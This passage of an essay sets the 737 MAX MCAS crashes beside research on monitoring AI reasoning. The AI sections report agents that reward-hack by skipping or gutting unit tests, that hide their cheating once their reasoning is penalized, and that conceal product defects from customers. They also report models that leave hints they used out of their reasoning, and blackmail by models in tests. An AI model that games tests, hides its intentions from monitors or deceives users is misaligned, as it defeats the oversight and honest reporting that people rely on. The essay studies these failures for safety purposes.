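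But the crew used the switches with the aircraft badly out of trim. The first MCAS activation had moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the cockpit's trim scale, and the stabilizer was at only 2.3 when the crew cut off the motor. The captain had to pull with a force of about 80 pounds, and later more than 100, to keep the nose from dropping.

The crew could now trim only with the hand wheel. In simulator and test-rig trials after the crash, even a single turn of the wheel was extremely difficult, and returning the stabilizer to neutral would have taken about 40 turns. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces this part of the Ethiopian analysis. The captain could not help with the wheel because he needed both hands on the column. When the trim motor came back on, he made two very brief nose-up inputs, and MCAS activated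 five seconds later. The FAA had told pilots to leave the motor off, but that instruction depended on their being able to trim by hand.

The bulletin may have misled the captain. Boeing described a sensor failure condition that occurs during "manual flight only," but the sensor could fail at any time, and only MCAS activation depended on the autopilot being off. Ethiopian investigators suggest that the captain may have expected the autopilot to make the problem disappear, which would explain why he repeatedly tried to engage it. They also suggest that he may have been following his training manual, which recommended using automation to reduce workload when something went wrong, and nothing he said in the cockpit shows which explanation is right.

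### The assumed four-second response

Boeing had assumed pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within four seconds. MCAS could complete less than half of its movement in that time, but all of it in 10 seconds. The captain of Ethiopian 302 was already pulling on the column when MCAS activated, but he did not use the trim switches until 14 seconds later.

Boeing had early evidence against its assumption. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an internal email from November 2012 about simulator tests of an MCAS failure. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic." In certification, a failure that takes pilots that long to counter can be classified as catastrophic, which requires special design safeguards. Boeing eventually assumed that pilots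 would respond in four seconds or less, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category. It did not tell the FAA about the slow response, and the House committee found that no rule specifically required it to.

In the email, one employee also asked whether pilots who had been trained on the system, or knew about it, would react quickly enough. A colleague who had flown one of the sessions and reacted faster replied that this needed more analysis. The slow pilot worked for Boeing and was taking part in a test of MCAS, so probably knew more about the system than any airline pilot did at the time. Knowing about a system therefore doesn't guarantee a fast response when it fails.

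Boeing's later tests were also easier than a real failure. According to the NTSB, Boeing made the simulator's stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. The stick shaker did not activate and their speed and altitude readings agreed, so the runaway stabilizer was the only problem they had to recognize.

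On the real flights, the same false reading triggered warnings that required several procedures at once. A stick shaker calls for stall recovery, in which the pilot lowers the nose, while IAS DISAGREE calls for a checklist with set values for pitch and engine power. By the time MCAS activated, the crews already had reason to suspect a stall or bad airspeed data. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked the speed sensors. The board recommended diagnostic tools to show pilots which action to take first.

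### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The EAIB gave repeated MCAS activation as the probable cause of the Ethiopian crash. All the contributing factors it listed concerned the aircraft, Boeing's safety assessment or the information Boeing provided. One was that Boeing had not answered questions from the airline after the Lion Air crash, and the answers could have made the procedure clearer. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to "disclose early and attentively" the problems with MCAS, according to Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX crash* (2022).

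American and French investigators thought this account left out the crew's part in the crash. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. The BEA accepted that MCAS played a part but wanted the report to list the crew's errors too. The pilots had not completed the stall recovery or unreliable airspeed procedures, had used too little electric trim and had not reduced thrust when the aircraft was going too fast. The BEA also thought the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying time, seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. The two agencies published their comments separately and protested that leaving them out of the final report broke international rules, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

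Much of the disagreement is about speed. The engines stayed near takeoff power throughout the flight, and the BEA argues that the excessive speed, together with the poor trim, made both the column and the hand wheel unmanageable. The Ethiopian investigators reply that the wheel was extremely hard to turn at 220 knots as well as at 340, and they blame the force on the column instead. Their trials suggest that slowing down might not have freed the wheel, but they do not rule out speed as a factor, because the wheel could have been even harder to turn at 340 knots.

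The investigators also explain the high power differently. The BEA is right that the pilots did not reduce thrust, even after both had called out the speed. But the false sensor reading had stopped the autothrottle from reducing power automatically, without any warning to the pilots. According to the Ethiopian analysis, no document for flight crews mentioned this possibility. Boeing's message about MCAS did not mention that the same sensor could affect the engines. The captain's display also marked his speed as dangerously low even as the number kept rising. The French comments describe the crew's mistakes better, but the Ethiopian report better explains how the aircraft made them more likely.

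### Experiments on automation that shows its reasoning

The three flights also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of what the crews knew. Controlled experiments are better for this, but most test a different kind of disclosure. Researchers call automation transparent when operators can see what information it is using, what it is doing and why. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in their systematic review of work in safety-critical fields, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

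When operators responded to an automated system's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their performance and their understanding of the situation without adding to their mental workload. The effects varied with the task, the type of automation and how well the extra information fitted into the main display. The review's conclusion did not extend to a third group of experiments, in which people only monitored the system.

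This evidence counts against the idea that showing people more about an automated system necessarily overloads them. It does not show that a longer manual would have saved either aircraft, because the experiments were about information that operators see while they work. They also did not recreate the conditions in the MAX cockpits, where crews faced a stick shaker, heavy controls and an aircraft close to the ground.

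MCAS could have shown pilots a simple message on a display, such as "Angle of attack 75°, moving nose down." The Ethiopian pilots could then have recognized that the angle was absurd and that something was acting on it, even if they had never heard of MCAS. The Lion Air error was smaller and might have been harder to spot. A faithful chain of thought gives an overseer this kind of real-time information.

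### How much the knowledge was worth

The October 28 flight shows that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing about it if they noticed that the trim motor was misbehaving and had time to experiment. But pilots could not be relied on to do this. On Lion Air 610, a different crew in the same aircraft repeatedly countered MCAS without using the cutout switches.

Ethiopian 302 is limited evidence about knowledge because nobody established what the pilots had absorbed from the notices. They did carry out the central instruction, but it was not enough. By then they also needed to know to restore the trim before cutting off the motor, and that the engines would stay near takeoff power unless they intervened. The notices put too little emphasis on restoring the trim first and did not mention the engine power.

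Sinnett's doubt that understanding MCAS would have changed the outcome is therefore more plausible for the Ethiopian flight than for the Lion Air flight he was discussing. The Lion Air 610 crew had already extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from activating for almost two minutes. One sentence in the manual explaining this effect could have given them a reason to keep the flaps extended.

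## A 2025 training experiment in which penalized reasoning was hidden

A reasoning model's chain of thought can give an overseer the kind of live explanation that the 737 MAX crews lacked. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which tested how much this explanation helps a monitor and what happens when the monitor's verdict affects training. According to OpenAI's own account, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), reading the reasoning made cheating much easier to catch, but penalizing the reasoning produced a model that still cheated and no longer wrote about it.

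### Catching an agent that cheats on tests

The agent was a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. The researchers gave it partly written programs and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short piece of code that checks whether other code gives the right result. The agent alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing files.

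An agent can pass the tests without writing a working program, for example by changing the tests or making the computer skip them. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high training score without doing the task is called reward hacking. During training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its practice tasks. Each time, the rate of cheating rose sharply until the researchers noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed it.

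The agent was often open in its reasoning about what it was doing, and sometimes wrote "Let's hack." In one example, it planned a function and wrote, "This should skip all tests." In the code, it attributed the skipping to an unfinished component. Someone who read only the code might have thought this was a temporary measure, but the reasoning made the purpose clear.

The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model, which the researchers gave a simple prompt. They compared a version that had access only to the agent's actions with one that also had access to its reasoning. OpenAI calls the version with the reasoning "far more effective," and its chart shows that the action-only version caught almost no hacks that the other missed. The chart leaves out hacks that both versions missed, so it is better evidence of which monitor to use than of how much cheating went undetected.

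A weaker model could supervise a stronger one here because recognizing a stated plan is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. OpenAI expects this advantage to grow as agents do more complex work. A bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find unless the agent has written in its reasoning that it is planting one.

### What the penalty changed

The researchers then lowered the agent's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. This is obfuscation, in which the reasoning text no longer shows an intention the model still acts on.

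In one case the penalized agent began its reasoning with "Nothing problematic here" and discussed several possible causes of a failing test. It then replaced the test's only check with a statement that does nothing. The agent had briefly mentioned adapting the test to the program's behavior, but a reader could easily have taken that for one option among several.

The monitor used for the penalty saw only the reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study that kind of supervision in isolation. OpenAI acknowledges that such a crude hack was possible only because the monitor was limited in this way. A monitor that read the code could have caught the hack, since the deleted check was plain to see there, but a subtler hack would have been harder to find.

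### Why training favors hidden cheating

Suppose the agent earns 1 point when the tests pass and loses 1 point when the monitor flags its reasoning. Honest work passes the tests 30% of the time, while cheating always passes. The monitor flags every openly stated plan to cheat and nothing else.

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
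| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, open and hidden cheating earn the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the agent from writing down its plans. The penalty makes open cheating earn less than honest work, which explains why the agent did more honest work. But hidden cheating still earns the most, so once the agent happens to produce some, training makes it more frequent.

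The agent doesn't have to know that a monitor exists for this to happen, because cheating earned the highest rewards when the reasoning text did not mention it.

A larger penalty may not help. Let *p* be the chance that honest work passes the tests, *c* the size of the penalty, *h* the share of hidden cheating that the monitor still flags, and *f* the share of honest work that it flags by mistake. Honest work then earns *p* − *fc* on average and hidden cheating earns 1 − *hc*, so honest work pays better only if

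(*h* − *f*) × *c* > 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 0.3, *h* is 5% and *f* is 3%, the penalty has to be more than 35 points on a task worth 1 point. If the monitor flags hidden cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. A larger penalty also increases what the agent gains by hiding the 5% of cheating that the monitor still catches.

It is safer to fix the tests so that cheating no longer passes them. Cheating then gets no reward, whether open or hidden, so honest work gets the most. The agent also has little incentive to hide cheating on easy tasks, because honest work nearly always succeeds there.

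This couldn't have happened with MCAS, which would have moved the stabilizer in the same way whether or not anyone had read Boeing's description of it. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't change the model either, but training the model on a reader's judgment of that reasoning can change both what it writes and what it does. Regulators could have acted on a full description of MCAS without making the description less accurate, whereas an AI developer has to be careful about how it uses what it reads.

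### Training that changes the reasoning indirectly

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on it. The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so if training teaches it to avoid a subject in its answers, it may start avoiding the subject in its reasoning too. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), calls this spillover and considers it a plausible threat to monitorability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and suspects that spillover is part of the reason. This is only a guess, based on the observation that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself.

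Training on outputs can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that this sometimes happens early in training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The improvement depends on the training data, particularly their variety and whether they include practice in following instructions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on instruction while still doing the task. A model with more of this ability could hide more, though it won't necessarily do so.

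Cost is another source of pressure, since a model that writes less is cheaper to run. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to give shorter responses. The penalty for length applied only when all the model's attempts at a question were correct. An AI judge then rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The loss was modest, but it occurred even though the penalty had nothing to do with misbehavior.

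Haskins and colleagues (2026) ran a stranger experiment. They trained the same open model on made-up documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. None of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning, and the training did not reward or penalize the reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the model denied the defect in 56% of conversations about defective products, up from under 1% before the training. The monitor caught only 39.5% of these denials.

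In this experiment, a description of the oversight was enough to change the model, which sharpens the contrast with MCAS. The result also matters for published research, because developers train models on large amounts of public text, some of it about monitoring. However, the experiment used documents written to produce the effect, and such material would make up a far smaller share of ordinary training data.

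### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have also accidentally put training pressure on the reasoning. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that the code assigning rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

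Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about 0% in earlier models to 3.8% in this one. That rate is still low, and the increase may have nothing to do with the error, because the model was also more capable in general.

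Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists a much smaller technical error with Opus 4.6. It affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, the mistake seems to have come from confusion within the company about whether to protect the reasoning. Redwood does not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, partly because the company's case for the safety of its models doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

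Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, so catching rare mistakes requires automated searches.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built an automated search and found that the company had made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, several generations of its Instant models and two smaller models as affected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that were harder to measure.

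OpenAI's evidence was that access to the reasoning had made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a monitorability test had stayed roughly constant during the affected training. Redwood, which saw a draft before publication, mostly agreed with the conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

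The remaining concern is that training suppressed rare statements. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one of every thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 in a million of all training attempts would be affected, too few to show up in either of OpenAI's measurements. But the training run was so large that this might still be enough to stop the model from mentioning the goal. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

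The closest parallel on the 737 MAX is the "AOA disagree" alert, which a software mistake had disabled on most of the aircraft. In both cases, an error weakened a signal meant for the people supervising the system. The AI companies handled the discovery better because they published their mistakes, while Boeing kept quiet about the alert for over a year. But Boeing could work out exactly which aircraft were affected, whereas neither AI company can say exactly what, if anything, has disappeared from its models' reasoning.

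### The cost of leaving the reasoning alone

In response to the 2025 experiment, OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong optimization pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models. Korbak and colleagues later listed such pressure among other threats to monitorability. OpenAI kept its policy after discovering the accidental grading, and Anthropic has a similar one. Anthropic reports one deliberate exception, in which filters with access to earlier models' reasoning helped select examples for a new model to imitate.

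A developer that follows the policy gives up the improvement seen in the experiment, where the penalized agent completed more tasks honestly. It also gives up the most direct way to correct a model whose reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. Instead, it has to find out why cheating earns reward and fix that, which can take much longer. Anthropic, which also avoids training directly against its monitors, spent several months developing a remedy for the blackmail its models committed in tests.

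Users face a drawback too, since they may not see the raw reasoning. It may contain material that a company doesn't want to show customers, so OpenAI suggests giving them only a summary or a sanitized version from a separate model.

The policy seems worth following as long as monitors rely on the reasoning, because penalizing the reasoning in the experiment brought only a small improvement and an almost total loss of visibility. But the policy cannot prevent spillover from training on outputs or repair a model whose reasoning has already become less informative.

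### Training that rewards informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair such models by training the reasoning directly, without a monitor. Their reward measures how much reading a model's reasoning helps in predicting its output. In information theory, this is the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the task.

For each task *x*, the model makes *n* attempts, each with its own reasoning *z* and output *o*. The method then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the *n* pieces of reasoning. The reward for attempt *i* is

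(1 / length of *oᵢ*) × [log P(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log of the average of P(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*) over all *n* attempts].

Suppose the bookkeeping agent that invents a $40 expense has an output of a single token, so the length is 1. In one of four attempts, the agent writes in its reasoning that it will invent an expense, and then does so. The invented expense has a probability of 80% after that reasoning and 10%, 5% and 5% after the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 25%, so the reward is log(0.80 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If all four pieces of reasoning had been equally vague, the probability would have been the same after each one and the reward would have been zero.

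This removes the incentive that led to hidden cheating in the 2025 experiment. An agent loses no reward by writing that it is about to cheat, and vague text gets little reward whether or not the agent cheats. Because the reward doesn't depend on any monitor's verdict, training also can't push the model towards whatever a particular monitor misses.

A model could get the reward by developing a private code, such as using an innocent phrase every time it was about to cheat, since the phrase would predict the output perfectly. To discourage the model from giving old words new meanings, the researchers added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They also capped the reward for reasoning that was already informative, which focuses training on the least informative cases.

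In one test, the researchers started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that they had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests without alerting a monitor. The table compares this model with versions that received the new training or a simple reward for writing more.

| Measure | Before | After the new training | After a reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hacked the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
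| Attempts that solved the task | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Before the new training, about 85 of every 100 attempts were hacks that the monitor missed, compared with about 17 afterwards. Most of this improvement came from the model hacking less often, because the training shifted it towards reasoning that already tended to lead to correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

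The method worked better on the model that had learned from documents to conceal product defects. The share of false denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, and the share of conversations about defective products in which the model made such denials fell from 56% to 24.5%. The method restored the model's reasoning more fully than its honesty, because the model still lied far more often than it had before reading the documents.

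The training also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. The training raised the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, from 64% to 75%. A developer that suspects accidental damage could therefore try the method without first finding out what the model had stopped mentioning.

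The same measure might also prevent the damage. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed that a monitor can use reasoning only if the reasoning carries some information about the output and the monitor understands that information. They added the measure to training against a monitor to try to keep the reasoning from degrading.

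These results make the 2025 finding look less conclusive, since some kinds of pressure on the reasoning evidently improve it. But the models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had caused most of the damage themselves. They have not established whether the gains last through further training or a model's attempts to get around them. The method could also become less useful as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models did. The reward also requires comparing several attempts at the same task, which takes a lot of computation for agents that work through many steps, the systems developers most need to monitor.

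## Tests of whether models mention the hints they use

A model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, even if training never penalized the reasoning. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### How a hint test works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these changed answers where the chain of thought mentions it.

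Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the hints change 200 of its answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

Some answers would have changed without the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If chance explained 40 of the 200 changes in the example, and the reasoning in those cases didn't mention the hint, the true disclosure rate would be 50 out of 160, or about 31%.

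### Anthropic's 2025 results

Anthropic's April 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this kind of test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The six types of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim about the model's earlier answer, and an answer key obtained without authorization.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the study's disclosure rates as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints for brevity. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome improved disclosure modestly before the gains leveled off. In a separate experiment, models trained to exploit hints as a form of reward hacking mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

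OpenAI's cheating agent, by contrast, often wrote out its plans, probably because it had to work out how to skip the tests, whereas a model given a planted answer only has to copy a letter.

Other changes to training have had more effect. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually reliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but it seldom mentioned the hints in its reasoning. Four modified training methods each made the model mention them much more often. These methods also made the answer depend more on the written reasoning and less directly on the hint, which suggests that the mentions played some part in how the model reached its answer.

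Some stages of training can also make models less likely to disclose the hints they use. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model. After a stage in which the model learned to imitate examples, it followed 19% of the hints and concealed the hint in 43% of those cases. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed 15% of the hints but concealed the hint in 57% of those cases, often by constructing an argument for the hinted answer and presenting it as its own.

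### Reasoning and answers in 2026

The rates of 25% and 39% are for models from early 2025. Young's own tests covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used 498 questions with the same six types of hint. Another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. On average, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

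The table gives the rates for five types of hint. The sixth, which moved the hinted option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
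| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this option by unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models most readily acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. This is mildly reassuring for oversight, because those are the hints a monitor most needs to catch.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, so the higher average does not show that models became more open about using hints. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model's host may have updated DeepSeek-R1 between the two tests.

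The scoring method alone can greatly change the measured rate of acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The methods differed most on the professor hint, where one found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases, but a judge that checked whether the model had relied on the professor's opinion found one in only 53.9%. A passing mention may be enough to prompt a monitor to look more closely, but the stricter rate is more relevant to an investigator who wants to know why the model chose its answer.

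A third paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the models' written reasoning with their answers in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. It searches both texts for words associated with the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

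A reader who saw only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. In an extreme example, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

Many of these answers were a single letter, which is a natural way to answer a multiple-choice question and not necessarily a sign of concealment. For example, Step-3.5-Flash worked out the correct answer to an anatomy question, noted that the supposed answer key gave a different one, and replied only "C."

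Other answers were misleading. On a question about patients with diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported the correct option, but its answer defended the hinted one with a medical explanation that had not appeared in the reasoning. A user who saw only the answer would have had no sign that the model added the explanation afterward.

The 11.8% of cases in which neither text mentioned the hint are the most worrying for chain-of-thought monitoring, but the figure is approximate because a keyword search can miss paraphrases and count accidental matches. The list included common words such as "source" and "consistent," which may well appear in long reasoning unrelated to the hint. The stricter judge in *Lie to Me* found no acknowledgment in about 30% of nearly the same cases.

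### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on written reasoning. It says an explanation must be sound, include the factors that mattered and identify the steps the answer actually depended on. It argues that a chain of thought often meets none of these requirements, partly because of how language models work.

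A model runs many calculations in parallel, but its text presents one step after another, so the text can describe at most one of several routes to the answer. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined remembered, approximate sums with other calculations. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

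Because a model can have several routes to an answer, it may not need every step it writes down. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model can still answer 12. Models also sometimes correct errors silently. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so a person who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

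Barez and colleagues worry that readable reasoning makes people too confident. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, they estimated that 244 treated the reasoning as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can be dangerous, such as autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers). They want independent checks that the stated steps affected the answer, but they don't want developers to abandon written reasoning, which is useful for communication.

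More recent evidence supports part of this argument. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports experiments in which models had to answer after a run of meaningless filler text. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another, so the model was evidently doing useful computation that did not appear in the text.

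However, filler only lets the model do more computation in parallel. Unlike a written step, it can't carry an intermediate result back to the lowest layer. Most of the other examples involve problems short enough to solve without writing anything.

### Omission and falsehood

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that hint tests treat an incomplete account as a false one. Any short description of a model's calculation has to leave things out, so the reasoning may accurately describe part of how the model reached its answer without mentioning the hint.

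Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. At least 80% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer failed the usual hint test, because the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis. For some combinations of model and hint, this often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it even without mentioning the hint.

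They also had the models answer each question many times. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of its attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Repetition made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or used black squares to mark the answer.

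Repeated attempts could therefore help an investigator find some influences that a single answer leaves out. They help less when a monitor must judge one piece of reasoning before an agent acts. It matters little to that monitor whether the missing fact makes the account false or only incomplete.

### Reasoning that a task requires

A stronger reply to the critics is that most hint tests use the kind of influence that is easiest to hide. A model can copy the letter of a hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to Dhoot and colleagues, the paper distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already reached from reasoning the model needs to reach its answer.

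The agent that invents a $40 expense to balance a firm's accounts could decide to do this within its layers and write a harmless excuse. To hide $40,000 across many accounts while keeping every monthly total consistent with the bank's records, it would have to keep track of many intermediate results. A model that can't do this within its layers has to write out at least some of the work.

Emmons and colleagues compared simple hints with complex ones that a model had to decode. A complex hint might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3 and letters are numbered from A = 0. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. The Gemini models in the original study often used simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance, and often wrote out the decoding when they did.

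Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so newer models can still use simple hints without acknowledging them. For complex hints, GPT-5.5's difference fell to 5 points and most models were close to zero. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, although it received a different type of complex hint.

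This experiment doesn't show why concealed use became rare. The models may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or they may have been less inclined to follow a hint once they had to write out the steps. If the second explanation is right, there is less protection, because further training could change a model's tendency to follow hints without making it more capable.

Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy with and without reasoning. On hints that involved multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

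The models often wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. Unmentioned use never exceeded 30% for any model on any type of complex hint. This is encouraging, but an agent that writes out its reasoning only by habit could stop under the kind of training pressure that led OpenAI's agent to hide its cheating.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend on the reasoning they write. They inserted an error into a model's reasoning, cut off the rest and made the model continue. When the error was an altered number, the small model Gemma-2-9B carried it through to a wrong answer in about 4% of cases on school math problems, but about 65% on harder arithmetic. It evidently didn't need the written steps on the easy problems. The pattern was weaker in a small model trained specifically to reason, which followed planted errors less often.

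### Informative reasoning that is not faithful

METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a tool, like a scratchpad, rather than as a report on the model's thinking. An overseer then has to ask whether the model needs the tool for the behavior in question and whether using it leaves recognizable traces.

METR gave models math problems they had failed in all 10 attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so the models were unlikely to guess them. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer directly. Others required work. For example, a fake software record gave the answer as the number of characters in a phrase plus 4,002.

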